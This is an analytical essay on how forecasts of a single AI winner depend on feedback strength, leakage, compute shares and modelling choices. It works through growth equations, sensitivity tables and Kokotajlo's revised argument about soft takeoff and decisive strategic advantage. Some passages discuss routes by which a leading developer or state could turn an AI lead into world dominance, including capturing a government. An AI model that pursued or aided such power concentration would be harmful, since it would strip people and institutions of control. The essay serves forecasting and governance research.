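# How sensitive forecasts of a single AI winner are to feedback strength and leakage

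## Unipolar and multipolar outcomes and the numbers behind them

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of takeoff differ on how fast it will be and who will come out ahead. Some end in a unipolar outcome, where one developer or country gains a lead that the others cannot contest. Others end in a multipolar outcome, where several actors stay close enough to constrain one another. The leader is the most advanced developer or country at a given time, and the follower is its closest pursuer. Each forecast's outcome depends on assumptions about a few quantities, such as how fast AI can improve AI and how quickly the leader's discoveries reach everyone else. Nobody knows these quantities well, so it matters how much the outcome would change if they took other values.

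### Takeoff and automated AI research

Researchers measure takeoff in several ways, two of which are described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by capability, as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain). He called it slow if it takes decades to centuries, moderate if months to years, and fast if minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic measure, by which takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent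 of the cognitive tasks in the global economy and AI that could do all of them.

These measures can diverge, since capability may jump inside a laboratory well before it has any economic effect. The capability measure is more useful for analyzing a contest between developers, because a developer can build up a lead before it sells any product based on the new capability.

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on AI systems doing the work that an AI company's research staff do now. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides this automation into stages. An "Automated Coder" can replace a project's entire coding staff. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" also matches the best human in research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The project then no longer needs human researchers.

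Automated research matters here because it could create feedback. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three loops that could drive one: AI writing better AI software, designing better chips, or (with robots) building more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Forethought expects the software loop to start first because its delay is the shortest and the work is entirely virtual. It expects an explosion that ran on software alone to concentrate power with whoever owned the AI chips and algorithms, so the case for a single winner depends mostly on the software loop. It expects an explosion that needed new chips or factories to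 spread power along the semiconductor supply chain and across industrial countries.

Software and hardware combine in a quantity called effective compute. Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI. Effective compute multiplies it by the software level, A, which is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute:

effective compute = A × compute

A developer that doubles its software level, A, on the same chips doubles its effective compute, just as it would by buying a second data centre of the same size. A leader with twice the follower's chips and three times its software level has six times the follower's effective compute, and it can increase its software advantage without waiting for more chips to be made.

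Most published takeoff models describe one developer or the world as a whole. Davidson's measure includes no rival developers, and the AI Futures Model simulates one leading project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop within a single research system, including the delay before a capability gain speeds up research. Such models are relevant to how fast a leader might advance, but they include no follower that could copy the leader, catch up or fall further behind.

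Evidence about gaps between developers comes from far fewer models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that progresses through its own research and through advances that reach it from the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, simulates a leading and a following economic bloc. Even the better-known models without a follower have had little outside scrutiny. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model.

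### When a lead is decisive

The usual test for a unipolar outcome is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority in technology and other respects great enough that its holder could take control of the whole world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that whether an actor has this advantage depends on its situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, how large a lead in AI must be depends on what rivals have, including weapons that don't depend on AI.

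*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a unipolar outcome as one in which a nation gains a decisive advantage and uses it to control the course of the future. In one of its stories, a nuclear-armed state secretly reaches superintelligence and then achieves hegemony. The essay treats unipolar worlds, multipolar worlds and existential catastrophe as the three stable endings. It considers it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. That argument is about motives, which are separate from the question of who could dominate. A lead that nobody can contest makes an outcome unipolar whether or not the leader exploits it.

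Sytsma draws the same line between capacity and intent, and proposes an economic counterpart to Bostrom's concept. In a "decisive economic advantage", feedback between AI capability, investment and the use of AI in the economy widens the gap until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The idea is meant for a dispute that Sytsma considered largely qualitative until then. Sceptics of decisive advantage point to imitation, mobile capital and organisational limits, all of which have eroded technological leads in the past. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could emerge even if progress were gradual.

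Whether an outcome is unipolar also depends on who counts as an actor. One country may be far ahead of every other while three of its companies are about equally advanced, which makes the world unipolar among states and multipolar among developers. Forecasters have to specify which kind of actor they mean before anyone can check their forecast.

### Four claims in one forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, offers a convenient example. Its fictional company OpenBrain starts with rivals three to nine months behind, and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Suppose a forecaster concludes that a company in this position will end up as the only power that counts. That conclusion needs all of the following:

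- The company really is ahead when AI begins to automate research.
- Feedback enlarges the lead, because better AI does better research.
- Little of what the company discovers leaks to its rivals.
- The company can turn the resulting gap into power before the gap closes.

Each of these conditions can fail on its own. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he no longer expected any one company to have as much of a lead as OpenBrain has in AI 2027. Feedback may be too weak if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Rivals may read the leader's papers, study its products, hire its staff or steal its models.

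Turning a gap into power raises practical questions that a model of research progress does not cover. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks what material a given route to dominance needs (enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon, a wet laboratory for a biological one, only a computer for a cyberweapon), what counters exist, and how long the actor would have to control a superintelligence for the plan to work. A few hours of control might be enough for some routes but not others. In a model of an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, Gan explicitly assumes a loss of strategic position when one country overtakes the other, rather than deriving it from the equations for research progress.

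The forecast is correct only if all four claims are true, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the claims before it. If each of these is 80 percent, the forecast has a 41 percent chance of being correct. That chance rises to 81 percent if each is 95 percent and falls to 24 percent if each is 70 percent. How much one claim requires also depends on the others. Heavy leakage does less harm to a leader that can act on its advantage within weeks, and a small initial lead may suffice if feedback is strong and lasts.

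### The five numbers

Five uncertain quantities govern how the gap between leader and follower grows or shrinks.

- The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles; once AI does the research, a value above 1 means that progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips.
- The leakage rate, δ, is the share of the gap that closes each month because the leader's advances reach the follower.
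- The follower's compute share is the part of the relevant compute that the follower can devote to AI research.
- The parallelization exponent, p, sets the penalty for adding researchers who work at the same time: at p = 0.5, four times as many researchers, human or artificial, bring only twice the pace.
- The distance to the software ceiling, the level beyond which software on given hardware cannot improve, limits how far a lead in software can grow.

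The five bear on the size of the gap and how long it lasts, but none of them measures how large a gap must be to count as decisive. To judge that, a forecaster also needs a view of what a leader could do with a gap of that size and duration.

### Sensitivity runs and Monte Carlo simulation

A sensitivity run changes one or more of a model's inputs to see how the result responds. In a toy model with invented figures, the gap between two developers reinforces itself and would grow by 10 percent a month without leakage, but leakage closes 6 percent of it each month. The gap therefore widens by 4 percent a month, and after two years it is about 2.6 times as wide as at the start. Raising leakage alone to 12 percent reverses the result, so that the gap shrinks by 2 percent a month and about 62 percent of it remains after two years.

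Modellers most often change one input at a time and keep the others at their baseline values, a practice Tarantola and Saltelli describe in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*. This is easy to do and explain, but it can miss the combinations that matter. Suppose that in the toy model self-reinforcement can range from 7 to 13 percent a month and leakage from 3 to 9 percent. If only self-reinforcement changes, the gap always widens, since even 7 percent exceeds the baseline leakage of 6 percent. The gap also always widens if only leakage changes. But it closes if self-reinforcement is 7 percent and leakage is 9 percent.

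Monte Carlo simulation can find such cases. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller then counts how often each outcome occurred. With uniform draws from the two ranges above, the gap closes in about one run in eighteen, an outcome the one-at-a-time test would have missed.

A sensitivity test that changes one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues illustrate this in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019) by representing all combinations of three inputs as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within a ball that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. The equivalent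 ball fills about 16 percent of the space with five inputs and 0.25 percent with ten. In their review of highly cited papers across many disciplines, 42 percent failed to explore the inputs properly.

Modellers often conflate uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the results spread, with sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that spread. A sensitivity analysis might, for example, attribute 70 percent of the spread to one factor. The share of runs that end with a single winner is a result of uncertainty analysis, and finding which assumption produced that share requires a sensitivity analysis as well.

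Random draws have their own weakness, because somebody must choose the ranges. In the toy model with self-reinforcement at 10 percent and leakage at 6 percent, the gap still widens if we raise or lower both by a fifth, in any combination. The result is therefore robust near the baseline, but real uncertainty about leakage may be far wider than a fifth. The table holds self-reinforcement at 10 percent and changes only what the modeller believes about leakage.

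| Monthly leakage, assumed range | How the draws are spread | Runs in which the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 to 7.2 percent | evenly | 100 percent |
| 1 to 12 percent | evenly | 82 percent |
| 1 to 30 percent | evenly | 31 percent |
| 1 to 30 percent | evenly across doublings | 68 percent |

Every row uses the same equations. In the last row, the modeller gives equal weight to each doubling (1 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on), which favours low values. That choice alone more than doubles the share of runs with a widening gap. Such a share is the probability of an outcome only to the extent that the ranges, and the way the draws are spread across them, reflect well-founded beliefs. Sytsma's RAND simulations include both small shifts around a few illustrative cases and thousands of draws from deliberately wide ranges.

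Modellers also choose whether to correlate their inputs. Sytsma draws each parameter independently, while the AI Futures Project correlates some of its parameters, so simulations in which AI quickly gets better at coding also tend to have its research taste improve quickly. These correlations make extreme runs more common because several inputs push the result in the same direction at once.

Changing the input ranges, however, does not test an assumption that the modeller has left fixed. Saltelli and colleagues stress that uncertainty outside the chosen inputs, including uncertainty about the model's structure, stays unexplored. A model with a single developer has no input for leakage to a follower, so no number of random draws would reveal the effect of leakage.

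## A lead in months and a lead in capability

Suppose the leader's software level is 80 and the follower's is 10, and that the leader was at 10 six months ago. The leader then has a time lead of six months and a capability gap of 8 to 1. A leader can stay exactly six months ahead while the capability gap grows from 10-fold to more than 100-fold, or keep much the same gap while its time lead shrinks from years to weeks. A forecast that treats the two as one quantity can be badly wrong, as a well-known argument from 2019 was.

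### The basic growth model

Many models of automated AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software:

growth rate of A = k × E^p × A^(−d)

Here E is research effort at a given moment and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. If the parallelization exponent, p, is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 percent. The difficulty exponent, d, determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. At d = 0.5, each doubling of software cuts a given research staff's pace by about 29 percent.

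While people do the research, effort depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, effort equals the effective compute (software level times compute) that runs the AI researchers. If compute stays fixed, effort is simply proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(p − d)

The exponent p − d is the feedback strength. Each doubling of software enlarges the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate, but also makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers it. The exponent p sets the size of the first effect, and d sets the size of the second. Growth speeds up if p is larger than d and slows down if p is smaller.

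The returns to software research, r, express the same comparison as a ratio, p/d. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software can grow steadily only if the two effects cancel out, so that p times the growth rate of effort equals d times the growth rate of software. Software then doubles p/d times for each doubling of effort, and r is above 1 exactly when p is above d. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

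Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive from this model that each software doubling takes 2^(d − p) times as long as the one before. With p = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last if d = 0.5, and about 11 percent more if d = 0.75.

The equation treats thinking as the only input that matters. Epoch AI cautions that progress probably also needs experiments, and that better software may not much reduce the resources those experiments need. If so, the simple model overstates the feedback.

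### Why an identical follower is a delayed copy

Now add a follower with the same compute and the same p and d, which learns nothing from the leader. Its growth rate depends only on its own software level. When it reaches level 10, it grows exactly as fast as the leader did at level 10, and it needs just as long to get to 20. It retraces the leader's whole path six months late:

follower's A today = leader's A six months ago

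The time lead therefore never changes, whatever the value of r. The capability gap is the leader's level divided by the follower's. Since the follower is now where the leader was six months ago, the gap equals the factor by which the leader has improved in the last six months. If r is above 1, the leader improves by a larger factor in each six-month period, so the gap grows. At r = 1 the gap is constant, and below 1 it shrinks.

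This result does not depend on the particular equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, lets the rate of improvement, dA/dt, be any function f(A) of the current level. A follower governed by the same function still traces the leader's path after a delay, and the gap widens whenever f(A)/A rises with A. In one of the paper's examples, f(A) = A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential but, unlike in the basic model with r above 1, never reaches infinity at a finite date. A six-month lead would still mean a growing gap in capability.

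Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to national economies. If the United States produces eight times as much as the United Kingdom and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the ratio rises. Although both countries start on the same date, the difference in size amounts to a time lead, because the smaller economy reaches the larger one's starting size after a fixed delay and then follows the same path.

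### The standard example

The figures in this example are an original calculation, not a published model run. The leader automates its research in month 0 with a software level of 1, which is growing at a pace that would double it every two months. The follower reaches the same point in month 6. Both have p = 0.6, and only d changes between cases. When p and d differ, the leader's software level after t months is:

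A(t) = [1 − (p − d) × k × t]^(−1/(p − d)), where k = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347 per month

When they are equal, software keeps doubling every two months. The follower's level comes from the same formula with t − 6 in place of t. In month 6, with r = 1.2, the term in brackets is 0.792, and raising it to the power −10 gives a leader's level of 10.3. The follower is at 1, so the gap is about 10-fold.

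| Returns to software research | Difficulty exponent (d) | Gap in month 6 | Month 12 | Month 20 | Month 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 0.5 | 10-fold | 21-fold | 177-fold | about 83,000-fold |
| r = 1 | 0.6 | 8-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| r = 0.8 | 0.75 | 6.1-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.0-fold | 2.6-fold |

The time lead is six months in every cell. In month 20 with r = 1.2, the leader's software is at about 135,000 and doubles every 19 days, while the follower's is at about 765 and doubles every month. With r = 0.8, the leader is at 116 and the follower at 38. The follower is then growing faster, doubling every 3.5 months against the leader's 4.1, because growth slows along the path and the follower is at an earlier point on it.

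The 83,000 figure should not be taken literally. With r = 1.2 the formula reaches infinity in month 29, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that people who use such models generally expect them to fail before that point. The paper stresses the generation time, which is how long better AI takes to produce still better AI. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time falls towards zero. By month 26 the leader's software would be doubling every six days, much faster than anyone can currently train a new leading model. Training runs would have to become far shorter, or most gains would have to come from improvements that need no new run. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the 177-fold gap in month 20.

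The example also depends on p, which is set to 0.6, the top of the range Davidson and Houlden use (0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3). Lowering p to 0.3 while keeping r at 1.2 halves the feedback strength and cuts the gap in month 20 from 177-fold to 19-fold. Shortening the head start to three months while keeping p at 0.6 cuts the gap to a little under 19-fold.

But a two-month doubling time is slow by Davidson and Houlden's standards. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation speeds this up eightfold in the median case, to a doubling every 11 days. At that pace, a six-month lead amounts to 16 doublings, or a gap of about 65,000-fold, even if r is exactly 1. The value of r determines whether the gap widens, but the size of the gap also depends on how fast progress is.

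### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoff

In August 2019 Kokotajlo published an argument titled *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. By a soft takeoff he meant one that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. His own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from January 2021, restates the argument in an improved form before explaining what is wrong with it. The improved version goes roughly like this:

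1. In a soft takeoff, a technological lead of 0.3 to 3 years is probably enough for a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A soft takeoff can therefore produce such an advantage if some project starts with a lead of that length and keeps it for a few years.
3. Leads of that length are reasonably common today, and there could well be one in AI.
4. There is a reasonable chance that the leading project would keep its lead for a few years.
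5. So there is a reasonable chance that a soft takeoff gives someone a decisive strategic advantage.

Premise 1 rests on history. Kokotajlo thought that a 30-year lead was not enough to dominate the world for much of the past, but plausibly has been since the Industrial Revolution. In 2019 he imagined the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910 and judged that it could have conquered the world. One reader objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. From these historical comparisons, Kokotajlo conjectured that the lead required shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, so 30 years becomes 3 years if progress is 10 times faster and 0.3 years if it is 100 times faster.

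For premise 4, Kokotajlo weighed the pressures that would shorten a project's lead against those that would lengthen it. A project that refuses to sell its innovations loses revenue and may be outcompeted, and spies, hackers and departing staff carry secrets away. But only the project can use the innovations it keeps to itself, and its reputation attracts talent and investment. It may also lobby for rules that hold competitors back, or gain data as more people use its product. On balance, he thought the lead was more likely to lengthen than to shorten. He suggested that nobody managed to lengthen a lead this way during the Industrial Revolution because spies and copiers had decades to work and an entire economy to steal from, while a single company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

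He later concluded that his mistake was in premise 4, where he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. In his toy model, each project discovers new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has access to. If every project hoards everything, the leader's surplus of ideas grows but its time lead stays fixed. He compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach full speed.

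This is the delayed copy again, except that Kokotajlo measured the gap between the projects as a number of ideas, whereas the capability gap is a ratio. If each project discovers ideas in proportion to those it already has, its stock of ideas grows exponentially, which corresponds to r = 1. The number of ideas separating the two projects then grows, while the ratio of their idea counts stays the same.

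Real projects also draw on public research. Kokotajlo supposed that 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the other 90 percent are available to everyone. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

A rough calculation from his toy model shows how much this share matters. Public ideas add the same amount to both projects, so only in-house research increases the leader's lead in ideas. If a share s of the leader's new ideas is its own, then by the time progress is m times as fast, its lead in ideas has grown by a factor of about m^s. Its lead in time has changed by a factor of about m^(s − 1), so it shrinks whenever s is below 1. The table starts from a three-year lead and compares what remains with the lead that Kokotajlo's conjecture requires.

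| Share of the leader's new ideas found in-house | Time lead when progress is 10 times as fast | Time lead when progress is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.5 months | 0.6 months |
| 30 percent | 7 months | 1.4 months |
| 100 percent | 36 months | 36 months |
| Lead required for a decisive advantage | 36 months | 3.6 months |

The 2019 argument in effect combined the last two rows. In it, the required lead shrinks as progress speeds up, but the actual lead is assumed not to. With a 10 percent share, the leader has only about an eighth of the lead it needs when progress is 10 times as fast, and about a sixth when progress is 100 times as fast.

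Kokotajlo came to think that leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up. He wrote that for a project contributing little of that progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the 20th century. He still stood by premises 1 and 3. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for that figure, and in the table a 30 percent share gives the leader at most two-fifths of what it needs. For his claim to hold, the leader would also need something else, such as a longer initial lead or rivals that keep their discoveries from one another.

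According to the review, Christiano accepted that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company does not need to fight a government if it can take control of one through lobbying and other political means.

### Do time leads shrink when everything speeds up?

Kokotajlo came to think that acceleration by itself makes a single winner less likely. The size of this effect depends on whether a lead is decisive because of its length or because of the ideas it contains. A reader of the review suggested that the ideas matter rather than the length, and Kokotajlo replied that this might well be right and that his model was crude on the point. If the reader is right, a shrinking time lead is less reassuring than it looks. In the table, the leader with a 10 percent share loses almost all of its time lead but still gets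 slightly closer to the threshold, because the threshold falls faster than the lead.

The argument also assumes that public knowledge keeps pace with everything else. Kokotajlo questioned this in a 2025 debate with Davidson in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that leaks, espionage and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so if the leader's research runs 100 times faster than normal, a new product will be obsolete by the time a rival's engineers work out how to make it. Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since the copier has the same tools and some additional clues.

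Part of the disagreement was about who the follower was. Kokotajlo had pictured human engineers competing with a superhuman AI workforce, while Davidson had pictured capable AI on both sides. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the follower had an equally good AI workforce. Davidson accepted that a six-month lag could be too much to overcome in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He estimated that such a lag would give the leader about a million times as much effective compute, perhaps equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He added that the follower would get AI about as good as the leader's once software progress stalled.

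A follower slightly behind the leader can use its own AI to copy quickly, which helps it stay close, but one that is far behind copies slowly and falls further back. Kokotajlo estimated that a six-month lead, with progress running 100 times faster than normal, would be the military equivalent of a 50-year lead. That conversion holds only if the follower has no access to comparable AI during those six months.

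Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report*, the longer document behind his 2023 framework, argues that, other things being equal, a faster takeoff gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, which leaves fewer relevant actors and makes a decisive advantage more likely. This is consistent with a fixed copying lag. If a follower takes six months to absorb a discovery regardless of the pace of research, faster research means more discoveries are waiting to be absorbed at any given moment.

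### What the delayed-copy picture leaves out

The follower is a delayed copy of the leader only if its growth depends solely on its own software level. With leakage, the follower also grows by learning from the leader, so its time lag can shrink. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes an extreme case in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, and a fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would be ahead without having taken the earlier steps itself.

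The condition also fails when compute is unequal. In the basic model with p = 0.6, a follower with half the leader's compute takes about 1.5 times as long to get from one software level to the next, so its time lag grows with every step. Compute may matter for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, and the growth equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes it as an input separate from cognitive labour.

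If both developers face the same software ceiling, even a 177-fold gap eventually closes completely, without either learning from the other. The follower still reaches each level six months after the leader, but the leader stops improving at the ceiling, so the follower catches up six months later.

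## Returns to software research

In the basic model, a lead of fixed length produces a widening capability gap if the returns to software research, r, are above 1, and a shrinking gap if r is below 1. Nobody has observed r under the relevant conditions, because no developer has yet handed all of its research to AI while keeping its stock of chips fixed. The available estimates come from years when people did the research, so they need adjusting before they apply to research done by AI.

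### Estimates from human research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, begins with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows, and r is about 0.63. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives after a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Then r is about 1.7, and software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

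To estimate r for a real field, a researcher needs histories of efficiency and effort. Efficiency usually means how little compute a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Effort is harder to measure, and the usual proxy is the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

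| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It divides a 28 percent annual improvement in the median algorithm by about 7 percent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant field in the table and mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that put r for language models at least as high. The vision estimate has a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. A log-normal curve fitted to these percentiles puts about 16 percent of the probability below 1.

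Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. Gains in training combine with gains from elsewhere, such as better prompting or methods that let a model think faster, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software research also produces new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which might raise it by another factor of two. With these two adjustments, their best guess is 1 to 4. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers made all the past progress while their supply of chips was growing. More chips allowed more experiments, and each new scale of computing may have made new, easy discoveries possible. Both benefits would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

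These adjustments are judgements, and when the estimate of r is near 1, they matter more than the statistical error. Halving the vision estimate, with no other change, would raise the probability that r is below 1 from 16 percent to about 86 percent.

Estimates of r also depend on what counts as software. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If large models behave similarly, an AI workforce that was good at inventing model designs but poor at producing better training data would miss the larger source of past gains, and its r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

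### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Even with a reliable value of r, we would not know how much of the research AI does today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat r and AI's share of research separately. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips, and call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

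Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the strength of that loop, and progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. With compute fixed, there are two:

- Software affects its own improvement directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones harder or easier to find. In the basic model this loop has a strength of 1 − d.
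- Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. In the basic model with full automation, this loop has a strength of p.

With p = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the strengths are 0.5 and 0.6. They add up to 1.1, so progress accelerates. The sum exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds d, that is, when r exceeds 1. A fuller version of the model adds slower loops in which more capable AI earns money that pays for chips and data.

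Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition into a form that is easier to measure:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software) > 1

The basic model assumes that once AI does all the research, doubling the software doubles the effective workforce. The last two factors then multiply to 1, and only r matters. Before that point, their product can be much smaller because people still do part of the work and experiments still need chips. A developer could therefore have an r well above 1 and still see no self-sustaining acceleration.

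For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They set r at 1, reasoning that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Each doubling of software adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, research effort has to double whenever software doubles, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

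The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. Studies at the time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, a little under three-fifths of the strength required. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also describes tasks that people do, and labour is only one input to research.

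The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it depends on r. The paper lists several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the table shows what each would imply if research inputs still tripled every year. Only the row for threefold growth is the paper's own calibration.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
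|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7 percent |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the 9 percent figure is already enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the implied r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

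The 9 percent figure is an average, and recent index points have probably been worth more than earlier ones because early coding agents were of little use to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth more than 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite further evidence of this trend from an Anthropic comparison, in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet but could start to soon.

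### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires AI that is good at improving AI, but it need not be good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow" capabilities and those that raise economic output "broad" capabilities. Whether software progress meets the condition for acceleration depends only on narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, software gains must keep carrying over to them.

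Suppose the loop strengths add up to 1.1, but each 1 percent improvement in software weakens the carry-over to broad capabilities by 0.2 percent. The sum for broad capabilities is then 0.9. The developer's software improves at an accelerating rate, but its usefulness in the wider economy grows more and more slowly in percentage terms. This could happen if AI surpassed people at tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, but lacked the data to learn messier work.

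A gap in software level may exaggerate the gap in power, which matters for forecasts of a single winner. A leader might be far ahead in mathematics and programming but only slightly ahead in running factories or persuading governments. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might discover a much better way for models to learn from few examples, which would quickly improve broad capabilities too.

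Even software progress can accelerate and then stall. AI may be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and the parts it improves least then limit overall progress. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them need almost no compute, total efficiency only doubles. Some steps also have little room for improvement, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and while it lasts, it looks just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

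### The time each round takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, AI researchers have to design, train and deploy a successor before they benefit from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore models progress as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time.

If every round takes three months and squares the software level, which starts at 2, the level is 65,536 after a year and about 18 quintillion after 18 months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite on every date. If each round instead only doubles the level but takes half as long as the round before, the rounds last three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into six months, and the modeled software level grows to infinity by the end of that period.

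The paper proves that a model of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite and the total gains from all rounds have no upper limit. Both conditions are necessary. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink quickly enough, but 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. The gains per round do not need to grow.

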